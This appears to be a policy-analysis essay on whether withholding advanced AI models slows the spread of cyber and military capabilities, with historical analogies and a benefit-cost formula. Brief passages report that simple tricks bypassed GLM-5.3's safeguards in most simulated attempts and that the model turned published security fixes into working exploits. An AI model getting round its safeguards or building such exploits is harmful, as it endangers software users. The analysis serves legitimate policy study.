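Z.ai's next model gave the first real indication of how long a large jump in capability takes to spread. In August 2026 the company announced GLM-5.3, which it trained specifically to find software flaws. It delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports.

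Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived" outside their developers' control. GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, and simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so by this account, restricting the model kept the capability out of general circulation for about five months. Anthropic sells a competing closed model, which is a reason to look for other evidence.

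The other evidence is more mixed. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios and that the model completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading closed models. Barry of Epoch AI found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

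Barry's figure and AISI's 4 to 7 months may not measure the same thing, so the difference between them may not mean that the gap has widened again. AISI counted from one release date to another. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described the Epoch result in *The Epoch Brief* as a comparison between today's best open model and the best closed models of six to seven months ago. Counting back that far from late October leads to about the time of Mythos Preview, whereas counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August leads to January or February, well before Mythos Preview. A gap measured from today also grows every month until the next open release closes part of it. Anyone who uses a lag to plan a restriction needs to know whether it was measured between release dates or back from the present.

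Meanwhile, closed models kept improving. On December 1, the AI Security Institute described the results of its Zero Energy test as a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. A model that can substitute for Mythos Preview may not be able to substitute for GPT-6.2 Astra. Mythos Preview's capabilities took five months to spread, but that is an observation of only one jump.

### From a lag to an actor's waiting time

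If every attacker could use an open model on the day its weights appeared, a lag of 4 to 7 months would mean a substitution rate of roughly 1.7 to 3 a year, about two to three times Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated attackers. But Commey thinks the published evidence isn't yet enough to determine the rate for either side, because the lag between two releases, the time an actor needs to obtain a substitute and the time until that actor uses it are different quantities.

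The lag before an open release can overestimate or underestimate how long a particular group will take to get the capability. A spy agency that steals the weights doesn't have to wait for an open release. A small criminal group may need months after the release to find hardware and learn to use the model. Defenders may also need permission from an employer or a regulator to run it.

Commey suggests recording four dates for every model: the announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and the day a given kind of actor gets it working. The first three are often public. For GPT-2, 264 days passed between the announcement and the release of the largest weights, while for DeepSeek-R1 both happened on the same day. The fourth date matters most for deciding whether a restriction helps, but estimates of it are currently mostly guesswork.

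### Falling costs and overstretched enforcement

A restriction can weaken even if nobody leaks anything or changes a policy. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, explains this with a simple economic model in which each actor compares what a capability is worth to it with what acquiring it would cost. Once one developer has demonstrated the capability, the cost of reproducing it usually falls as chips improve, training methods need less computing and know-how spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring. This widens the gap between the number of actors who want the capability and the number the authorities are willing to let have it, and enforcement has to close that gap.

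An example with invented numbers shows how this can overwhelm an agency. Suppose five untrustworthy groups would pay $100 million for a capability, 50 would pay $10 million and 500 would pay $1 million. An agency that can watch 60 groups could easily watch them all at a price of $100 million and could just manage at $10 million. At $1 million, most of the groups would go unwatched, even though the agency was working as well as before.

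In Sytsma's framework, failure occurs only if several conditions hold at once, and policy can influence most of them. Export controls and rules on cloud access raise the cost of acquiring a capability. They mainly affect actors for whom the capability is barely worth the cost, so they do little to stop a government that would pay almost anything. The delay they cause is also limited. If the cost of reproducing a capability halves every year, a control that doubles the cost delays acquisition by one year, and a control that quadruples it delays acquisition by two.

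Governments can extend this time by choosing enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. For example, checking a few large cloud companies should scale better than investigating every possible customer. Sytsma still expects such controls to delay a capability's spread rather than contain it permanently.

This describes a long restriction better than the constant-rate model does, because an actor's chance of getting a substitute rises as the price falls. But the framework is deliberately simplified. It explains why controls weaken, but doesn't predict when any particular one will fail. It also assumes that each actor has to pay to acquire the capability. When a rival publishes the weights, the cost of obtaining the model drops to almost nothing for everyone on the same day, and only the cost of running it remains.

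### One release against many refusals

One developer can undo the restraint of all the others by releasing the capability. If ten developers have it and each independently has a 20% chance of releasing it, the chance that at least one does is about 89% (1 − 0.8^10). Even if each has only a 5% chance, the chance of at least one release is about 40%.

The calculation assumes the developers decide independently. If they all followed the same leader, the chance would be close to 20%. Real developers are somewhere between these two cases, since they watch each other but answer to different governments and investors.

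The problem remains even when every developer means well. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several people share a goal, each judges separately whether an action would serve it, and any one of them can act alone. Some will misjudge, and the person who most overestimates the benefits is the one who acts. Suppose a release would do more harm than good, and each of ten careful developers has a 20% chance of mistakenly thinking otherwise. At least one of them will probably release it. If the ten decided by majority vote, the chance of a release would be under 1%.

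A developer can reduce this risk by treating other developers' restraint as evidence against release. If nine competent laboratories have examined the same capability and withheld it, the tenth has some reason to doubt its own more favourable estimate. That reasoning is weaker if the others held back for commercial reasons rather than because they thought release was dangerous. The curse can also work in reverse when any single participant can block a release, because the most pessimistic judgement then decides. However, a mistaken veto is easier to correct than a mistaken release, because the group can reconsider it and published weights cannot be taken back.

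The release of GLM-5.3 shows that one company's caution can achieve little when another company disagrees about how long to wait. It doesn't prove that the curse is at work. Z.ai was worried enough to wait two weeks, and it may have been right that the benefits outweighed the harm, or it may have released the model for business reasons.

### Using the interval to adapt

Toner's 2025 argument for using "adaptation buffers" starts from these facts. The first developer to reach a capability in effect gives everyone notice that it will later become cheap and common. If nobody can prevent that, it makes sense to use the time before then to make the capability less dangerous.

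Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should concentrate on tightening cybersecurity, assuming that everyone will eventually have a Mythos-level model on their desk. Sytsma reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. The model may become impossible to control, but an attacker often needs other things to turn its advice into harm, and some of them may stay scarce. In biology, these could include pathogen samples or made-to-order DNA.

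Events after the release of GLM-5.3 somewhat support the view that society can adapt. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that little seemed to have changed more than a month after the weights came out, and that even an open release of Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less fine. A wave of serious software flaws, named "Black October", followed. Lambert still largely holds that view, though nervously, and expects an expensive period of repair but no collapse. Neither the quiet first month nor the wave of flaws shows what GLM-5.3 caused.

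Adapting also creates openings for attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the time between when a fix for the Firefox browser is published and when it reaches users' computers. Using about $1,000 worth of computing, GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the published fixes and built an attack that could read a visitor's files as soon as a web page loaded. Defenders who only find flaws faster could make this worse, so they have to use part of the time before others have the capability to speed up the delivery of fixes.

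The main objection to relying on adaptation is that some harms have no quick defence. A programmer may patch a software flaw within weeks, which is shorter than AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months. But the Covid-19 vaccines, the fastest new vaccines on record, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisation, and most of the world waited longer for doses. AISI's lag applies only to cyber, and the lag for biology could be quite different, but one of similar length would end before such a vaccine was ready.

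Toner's critics are right that delay is worth more in such cases, but the same rivals, thieves and falling costs still limit how long it lasts. Preparation for these harms has to begin before any developer reaches the capability, with measures that don't depend on knowing the exact threat, such as better ventilation, stocks of protective equipment and screening of DNA orders.

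## Judging how readily civilian AI becomes military capability

An army that obtains a capable model still has to adapt it for military use. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) lists the costs of this conversion, including research on particular military tasks, fitting the model to military hardware, testing it, and making it work with existing defence systems. Hickey, who wrote the paper at OpenAI, expects foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) to make conversion cheaper. A model that helps doctors diagnose patients could also help medics sort the wounded on a battlefield, and one that plans commercial deliveries could plan military supplies.

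How easily a model switches between tasks only partly determines how readily it becomes a military capability. A fielded capability requires access to a model, adaptation to the task, suitable data, integration with equipment and procedures, and people who know when to trust the result. Of these requirements, withholding mostly affects access.

### From a model to a working military system

Armed forces often want a model that runs inside a closed network. Researchers in Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit of China's People's Liberation Army, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. So they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise military source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries and ran it entirely within military networks. Reuters described the case in a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military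 researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

Withholding can slow this kind of access, since without GPT-3.5 the unit would have needed another source of summaries. But the researchers published their paper in 2025 and used a model from 2022, so withholding only the newest models would not have stopped them. A ban on Chinese customers might not have stopped them either. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, yet researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media. Such use may also become harder for providers to detect. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes Chinese work on hiding the evidence that one model has learned from another.

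Adaptation means fine-tuning the model for a military task or shrinking it to fit military hardware. A 2024 paper from the PLA's National University of Defence Technology described compressing an image-processing model so that drones could analyse live video even after losing communications. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Keeping weights private stops an army from modifying the original model, but it would probably have made little difference to these two projects, because image recognition doesn't require the large general models that companies withhold.

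An army holds most of the relevant data itself but may have trouble using it. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study from the security company Recorded Future, reports that PLA researchers complained in 2023 of having too little material on defence science and technology to train a model, and of difficulties in training on state secrets. A hosted model can fill part of the gap with synthetic data, as Claude did for the social media system, but the provider can cut off that supply.

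Developers have little control over how a model is integrated into military systems. Engineers have to connect it to sensors or command software, test it in realistic conditions and keep it supplied with current information. *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, warned in 2024 that large models can only draw on their training data and so can't replace up-to-date intelligence. Withholding a model doesn't slow this engineering work, although controls on chips may limit how many systems an army can run.

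The system's users also need practice, and they can get much of it on any reasonably good model. Haver thinks the PLA will have to experiment with AI, assess the results accurately and act on them, or it risks giving commanders worse intelligence than before. A group of PLA researchers also warned in February 2024 that the limits of ChatGPT-like tools in command systems could have catastrophic consequences.

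An army doesn't have to take these steps in order. It can build the network and train the staff with a mediocre model, then install a better one later. If that work takes two years, getting the better model six months late may not delay the army at all, but if everything else is ready, the army is delayed by the full six months. The value of withholding a model from an army therefore depends on what else that army still lacks.

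### What the spillover studies measure

Economists have measured civil-military spillover, the movement of technology, data or skills between civilian and military use. But the best-known results are about what civilian firms gain from the state, while a developer deciding on a release needs to know what militaries would gain from civilian AI.

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) studied whether government research spending displaces private research or encourages it. They used data on 26 industries in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, over 23 years, and on French firms from 1980 to 2015. A simple comparison would be misleading, because governments may fund industries that are already doing well. They therefore predicted each industry's defence funding from changes in the national defence budget and the industry's fixed share of it.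 Wars and changes of government move the national budget for reasons that have little to do with how any one industry is performing.

One study found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research. In the US aerospace industry, about $3.0 billion of defence research in 2002 produced an estimated $1.9 billion of additional private research. More American defence spending on chemicals also raised private research in the German chemical industry.

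The study closest to AI is *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), which identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and linked them to government contracts. A firm that works for a local police agency may gain access to its surveillance video, and agencies differ in how many cameras they have. The study compared firms before and after their first police contract, and compared contracts in places with many cameras per person to those in places with few. This separates the effect of the data from other benefits of a contract, such as money and political connections. Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released about two more commercial software products than firms with data-poor ones.

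The state here is the police rather than the armed forces, and the flow is again towards commerce. Patent research often studies flows in this direction too. In *Potential Dual-Use of Military Technology*, Acosta, Coronado and Marín (2011) examined which later patents cite military ones, to see how far military inventions are put to civilian use.

These numbers do not imply the reverse, that 10% more civilian AI research gives an army 5% more capability. Firms spend more when a government contract pays for a laboratory they can also use for commercial work, whereas armies adopt technology for different reasons. The effect of civilian research on military capability could be larger, because companies publish much of what a defence project would keep secret, or smaller, because an army still has to integrate the technology it adopts.

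Beraja and colleagues assume that a firm can use the same data and trained algorithms in both its government and commercial products. A company that uses data from shop cameras to improve its algorithms could therefore sell better ones to the police. The same mechanism makes it hard to withhold a capability from a state while selling it to that state's companies.

### Civilian nuclear help and the bomb

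Nuclear technology is a better comparison because researchers have tested whether help with civilian programs leads to weapons. The physical overlap is large, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for a bomb.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Civilian cooperation gives a country equipment and trained scientists, which make it easier to build a bomb later. In the standard example, Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test.

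Miller (2017) reached a different conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Miller accepts that an energy programme makes a country technically more able to build a bomb, but argues that it also creates political restraints. Other governments watch the programme and are more likely to notice secret work on weapons alongside it. The country also has more to lose from sanctions if its power stations depend on foreign fuel and parts. Taiwan depended on the United States for its nuclear programme and gave up its weapons work under American pressure.

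The two disagree partly because Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements, which can cover research reactors and the training of scientists, while Miller looked at programmes to generate power. A research reactor can provide plutonium and experience without making a country's electricity supply depend on anyone. Some of the link that Fuhrmann found may also exist because governments that already want a bomb seek civilian help for that reason, and that part would exist even if the help made no difference.

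Published weights are more like the knowledge and equipment in Fuhrmann's account than the power stations in Miller's. A military that has downloaded a model needs no further supplies from its developer and can use the model secretly. Hosted access keeps some of the restraints Miller describes, because the provider can watch for misuse and end the service. But a user who is cut off loses little if it can switch to an adequate open model, whereas Taiwan could not easily have replaced its American fuel.

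### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to explain why governments accepted foreign inspectors in their nuclear plants but not elsewhere. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It is low if the two look alike, are developed in the same way and are deployed in similar patterns, or if a country can quickly convert one to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper.

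If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, arms control inspectors need to see more to detect cheating. If the technology is widespread, they will also see secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe tested this argument on 24 military technologies.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or restricted inspection |
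| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

Nuclear plants are hard to distinguish from weapons facilities, but inspecting one reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but in this case the administration thought they would reveal too much about American military and civilian capabilities.

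Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be hard to distinguish from civilian AI. The same model can answer a customer's complaint or summarise an intercepted message, and converting it from one use to the other may take only new instructions or some fine-tuning. They also expect inspections to be revealing, because companies and armed forces use AI for so many purposes that an inspector could learn a great deal from their systems. Hickey considers computing power the most promising way to tell the two uses apart, but the computers that run climate models can also run military simulations.

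Some AI systems, such as a targeting system on an armed drone, are easier to identify as military than others, such as a language model on a headquarters server. Governments have sometimes dealt with this kind of difficulty by restricting only activities they could observe. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, for example, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons on the battlefield but not their production. Hickey similarly suggests limits on particular weapon platforms, which may be easier to check than limits on models.

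Although the theory is about treaties, its two variables also affect how much civilians lose when a provider withholds a capability. A provider that can't tell military from civilian requests can't block one without blocking the other, and the more widely civilians use the capability, the more they lose. Withholding AI therefore does civilians considerable harm, for much the same reasons that AI is easy to convert to military use.

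### Chinese military use of open models

The best-known early case is a June 2024 study by researchers from the Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities. They adapted Meta's Llama 13B, a small open-weight model, to analyse intelligence from public sources. They claimed their version could support strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions, but warned that current language models made things up too often to be used directly in this kind of intelligence work.

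DeepSeek's models seem to have spread faster. Haver judged in June 2025 that the PLA had very likely adopted them within months of their release and was likely using them for intelligence. The judgement about intelligence use rests on a defence contractor's claim that it supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based tool, and contractors have reason to exaggerate.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report citing Chinese military purchasing records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the records in some detail.

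| Date of record | Models named | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | Local adaptation on a military office network |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Development work for a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Writing software and building AI agents on an offline network |
| July 2, 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions |
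| July 10, 2026 | DeepSeek | Simulated attacks in a cyber training facility |

These records are good evidence that the Chinese military wants open models and plans to run them on its own machines, but much weaker evidence of what it can do with them. A notice describes what a buyer wants, and the supplier may deliver late or deliver something that doesn't work. As IANS notes, the committees named no real operation that involved DeepSeek. Some of the uses, such as medical records, would be routine in any large organisation.

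The report also makes two claims about Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), the company behind GLM. The first is that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence bureau visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The second claim, which relies on an American developer's assessment, is that Zhipu's newest model rivals Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits.

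Even if both claims are correct, they don't establish that the bureau has used the model in an operation or that Zhipu built it for the military. The bureau could simply have downloaded the weights. The visits would matter more if the bureau received something the public did not, such as early access, a version without safeguards or help from Zhipu's engineers. The two committee chairmen want tighter federal limits on Chinese models, and part of their evidence is in a classified annex, so outsiders can't check all of it.

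An American developer can't take these models away from the PLA by withholding its own, because Chinese companies made them. But if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, protecting hosted models from distillation could slow the development of later Chinese models and, with them, the PLA. The committees believe that much of China's apparent progress rests on such copying. Moonshot denies this about Kimi K3, which it attributes to its own innovations. If Moonshot's account is true of Chinese developers more generally, the same restrictions would have much less military effect.

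The US military and defence contractors also have significant interest in OpenAI's open-weight models, according to *The AI arms race's sneakiest tactic* (2026) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Stopping the publication of weights could therefore affect a country's own forces as well as its rivals.

Better evidence of a military advantage would come from exercises or operations in which units with a model outperformed similar units without one. Armies rarely publish such results, so the PLA may already have an advantage that outsiders can't see. In 2025 Haver thought it was still unclear how far the PLA would integrate generative AI into its intelligence work, or how well it would work. The purchasing records published since then add evidence of demand rather than performance.

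## Counting the benefits forgone

Keeping a capability away from an army or a criminal group usually means keeping it from some civilians too. The benefit forgone is what those civilians would have gained from it. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe, for example, whether a laboratory with the capability would have finished a vaccine a year sooner. An analyst can still make a useful estimate by splitting the loss into parts and stating an assumption for each.

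### A formula and a worked example

A rough estimate is

B × s × T × (1 − r) + L

where B is the yearly benefit if everybody could use the capability, s is the share of that benefit the restriction blocks, and T is the delay in years. People who lose access turn to the next-best tool, which supplies a fraction r of the blocked benefit. L stands for lasting losses, which continue after access returns.

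Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would be worth $400 million a year to biomedical researchers. A safety classifier blocks requests that account for a quarter of that value, and the developer needs nine months to make it more precise. Meanwhile, the researchers use an older model, which recovers 60% of the blocked value. The temporary loss is 400 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.4, or $30 million. If researchers also abandon a few projects for good, at a cost of $10 million, the total is $40 million.

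The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit | $400 million | $100 million to $1.6 billion | $17.5 million to $130 million |
| Share blocked | 25% | 10% to 50% | $22 million to $70 million |
| Delay | 9 months | 3 to 18 months | $20 million to $70 million |
| Supplied by the next-best tool | 60% | 90% down to 20% | $17.5 million to $70 million |
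| Lasting losses | $10 million | None to $60 million | $30 million to $90 million |

The yearly benefit adds the most uncertainty to the estimate of the temporary loss. A 10% error in the yearly benefit, the blocked share or the delay changes the loss by the same 10%, but the yearly benefit is the hardest of the three to estimate. A developer can estimate the blocked share by sampling the requests it blocks, and it has some control over the delay. The yearly benefit depends on the value of work that nobody has done yet, which is mostly guesswork.

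The same improvement in the next-best tool cuts the temporary loss by a larger fraction when the tool is already good. If it already supplies 90% of the blocked benefit, raising that to 95% halves the loss. But attackers may be able to use the same tool, in which case the restriction sacrifices less benefit but also provides less protection.

The formula treats the yearly benefit as constant, which is wrong for a technology that people are still learning to use. A tool might bring $1 million in its first year, $2 million in its second, and so on up to $10 million in its tenth. If access starts a year late and users catch up at once, they lose only the first year's $1 million. If they have to go through the same slow growth from the later start, they lose the tenth year's $10 million, because that year now falls outside the decade. The second case is more likely when people have to train staff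 or build products around the tool.

### What kinds of loss to count

Delayed gains in health and security belong in the temporary part of the formula, although some of the harm is permanent. A drug that arrives a year late still helps later patients, but not those who died during that year. A hospital that could have found a network flaw in March gains little from finding it in June if intruders used it in April.

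Follow-on discoveries are harder to count. Laboratories often build on each other's results, so withholding one result can prevent work that neither laboratory would have predicted. Some of that work happens later anyway, so L should include only the work that never happens and any loss from work still being late after access returns.

A restriction can also reduce competition. If only established companies get a capability, new firms may never enter the market, leaving customers with higher prices or worse products. The forgone benefit is mainly what customers lose, because a sale that moves from one firm to another is mostly a transfer. NTIA has warned that restricting model weights could also push investment and talent to more permissive countries. The restricting country would lose more from this than the world would, since those people would still be working elsewhere.

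Researchers who change fields take specialised knowledge with them and may not come back when the rule ends. Their new field gains something, so the loss is the difference in value between the work they would have done and the work they do instead.

Finally, many of the people harmed by withholding a capability never find out. A patient doesn't know that a blocked project would have led to a treatment, so appeals and user surveys leave that patient out. This is a reason to check whether the estimate omits such people, though the analyst should not count their loss twice if the delayed health gains already include it.

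### Invention secrecy in the Second World War

From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their patent applications secret. An order suspended the application and banned disclosure, with up to two years in prison for breaking the ban. Inventors could not appeal, but they could offer the invention to the government and seek payment later. The office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications filed, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all of them on November 30, 1945.

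Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this episode to study how secrecy affected firms and later invention. To measure the effect on firms, Gross compared their patenting before and after the war according to how much of their wartime work in a field had become secret. The main comparison included only firms that had patented before the war and had received at least one secrecy order, so it compared heavily affected firms with lightly affected ones.

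The estimates imply that a firm whose wartime applications in a field all became secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than a firm with almost none made secret, after adjusting for their earlier records. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. For firms with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, it was 67 points in 1946–50 and 40 points by the late 1950s. Firms with contracts from the government's wartime research office showed no clear effect.

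Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks a cut in research is more likely, because a switch to trade secrets should have been most visible among large firms.

Officials tended to choose important inventions for secrecy, so measuring follow-on invention required another comparison. Gross measured how often later patents cited secret patents, compared with non-secret ones of the same type and year, and then checked whether the gap depended on the length of secrecy. Because most orders ended together, an application from 1940 had stayed secret for years and one from 1945 for months.

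Secrecy did reduce follow-on invention from the patents of inventors without government research contracts. Relative to their non-secret counterparts, secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited later than those from 1940. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years afterwards, and then faded. Inventors eventually returned to the ideas, but a generation of follow-on work seems to be missing. Because the Patent Office only began printing citations in 1947, Gross also traced new technical words from patent titles and found a similar pattern.

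Secrecy kept some products off the market as well. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents were in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents were in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. Customers may have lost less than Du Pont, because other companies could have been selling products that did the same job.

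The policy did keep technology out of public view. New words from the titles of secret patents were no more common than other new words in books and other patents until 1945, when their use jumped. This is good evidence that the information stayed out of print, but it doesn't show that Germany or Japan could have used it. It is also unclear how much American invention suffered overall. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war, which suggests the total damage may have been limited.

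The closest AI equivalent would be a government order that stops a laboratory from publishing a method or selling a model. A company that withholds its own model differs because it chose to do so and can still use the model internally or sell limited access. The uneven effect on firms probably applies to AI too. Government contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, much as approved organisations can use a restricted model today, and small outsiders bore most of the loss. The effect also persisted for 15 years, which is a reason not to set L at zero just because a restriction is temporary. However, many firms cut off from one AI model can use another, whereas a firm under a secrecy order had no other way to sell the same invention.

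### The degraded GPS signal

The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS), and until May 2000 it deliberately added errors to the civilian signal. Under this policy, called Selective Availability, civilian receivers were accurate to about 100 metres instead of 30 metres or better. The Defense Department wanted to keep that accuracy from enemies while its own forces used an encrypted signal accurate to 21 metres.

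By the mid-1990s there were good substitutes. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) describes differential GPS, in which a ground station at a known position measures the error in the signal and broadcasts a correction. Commercial and government services of this kind were already accurate to close to one metre in most populated parts of the world. An enemy could also set up a small station in less than an hour, and American forces would have had trouble finding it. Even the Coast Guard and other federal agencies were planning systems to correct the errors the Defense Department was adding.

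The Defense Department replied that enemies were much more likely to use the plain civilian signal, which took less skill, and that its forces could jam or destroy local correction stations. The National Research Council committee doubted this, because it expected any enemy that could operate GPS-guided weapons to be able to install a correction station. It added that an accuracy of 100 metres was already enough to attack a city with chemical or biological weapons. The committee concluded that substitutes had "significantly undermined" the policy's military value, and preferred jamming the signal where there was fighting.

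The restriction had even hindered American forces. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* recounts that the Pentagon switched it off during the Gulf War because too few of its troops had military receivers.

The National Academies committee recommended setting the added error to zero immediately. The government instead promised in 1996 to end the policy by 2006, and ended it on May 1, 2000. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, said that according to threat assessments the change would have "minimal impact on national security", and that the military could now deny the signal in a chosen region. According to the US government's page *Selective Availability*, the government did not bring the policy back after the attacks of September 11, 2001 or during the wars that followed, and in 2007 it decided to buy new satellites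 without the feature. By 2000 the restriction was probably adding very little security, though it may have hindered less capable enemies in earlier years.

Its cost is much less certain. In *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, a study by the research institute RTI, O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues (2019) estimated that GPS was worth about $1.4 trillion to the US private sector between 1984 and 2017, with a range from $903 billion to $1.8 trillion. They interviewed nearly 200 experts and polled surveyors and smartphone users. They then subtracted the value that older technologies could have supplied, which is the next-best-tool term in the formula above. For most industries, they assumed that without GPS the country would have invested more in Loran, a system of land-based radio beacons.

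After that subtraction, the estimated benefit of GPS to shipping was negligible, because Loran and other existing systems already met most of the industry's needs. Yet O'Connor and colleagues expect that losing GPS today would seriously disrupt ports, since the government has switched Loran off. The amount to subtract therefore depends on whether people still have the next-best tool. A laboratory that reorganises its work around an AI model and then loses it may lose more than one that never had access.

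The $1.4 trillion is the value of GPS as a whole, not the cost of degrading the signal. Civilians could use GPS throughout the 1990s, and many who needed better accuracy bought corrections. Surveyors still needed corrections after 2000. The immediate gain went to users such as trucking companies, which needed only the accuracy of under 20 metres that they could now get without any extra service.

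O'Connor and colleagues' total at least gives an upper limit for the cost of each year of delay. They found that about 90% of the benefits came after the start of 2010, or roughly $150 billion a year, compared with about $5 billion a year before. Ending the restriction a year earlier would have gained some fraction of the $5 billion if it helped only the users of the time, or some fraction of $150 billion or more if it also brought every later use forward by a year. The smaller figure is probably the better guide, because a more accurate signal in 1999 would not by itself have produced smartphones or 4G networks any earlier.

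GPS resembles a hosted AI model in that the provider could improve the service for everyone at once. When it did, existing receivers became up to ten times more accurate overnight. The military could also replace a worldwide restriction with a local one, just as an AI provider can close one suspicious account instead of blocking a whole field for everyone. Neither comparison holds for published weights, which no provider can block or switch off. GPS is also an unusually favourable case for release, because an enemy still needed a missile or bomb to do harm with an accurate position, whereas some AI systems can carry out a cyberattack themselves.

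### Controls on dangerous pathogens

In 1995 a man with ties to a white supremacist group used a false letterhead to pass his home off as a laboratory, then ordered plague bacteria from a supplier by phone. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud, because no American law at the time banned him from having the bacteria. Congress responded with rules on transfers of dangerous pathogens, and tightened them after the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Laboratories then had to register and secure their samples, and staff had to pass a security check.

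Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, reviews research on the effects of these rules, including a 2010 study by Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University that compared publications on anthrax and the Ebola virus before and after 2002. The study used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules do not cover, as a control.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
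|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The researchers summarised this as a two- to fivefold rise in the cost of research on the regulated organisms. Some of the rise would have happened without the rules, since papers on the control organism also became more expensive. Dividing by the control's increase leaves about a 3.7-fold rise for anthrax and a 1.5-fold rise for Ebola.

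Even that can't all be blamed on the rules. Morse notes that the study did not account for the kind of research people were doing, and that animal experiments in high-security laboratories are expensive. Funding also rose sharply after 2001, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money may produce fewer papers with each additional dollar. Papers are also an imperfect measure of benefit, because one good vaccine trial is worth more than many minor articles.

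Some of the feared harms did not appear. The total number of papers on anthrax and Ebola went up. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act...* (2010) reports no mass exodus of American scientists and no sign that a few institutions had become gatekeepers. Collaboration with foreign scientists declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. New researchers entered the field after the laws passed, but many did not stay. The rules may have put them off, or they may have been students who finished their degrees and moved on.

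Scientists' reports suggest that the rules caused delay and expense more than they excluded researchers. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% said they had spent research money on required security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules affected their collaborations. But in a later survey, 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens.

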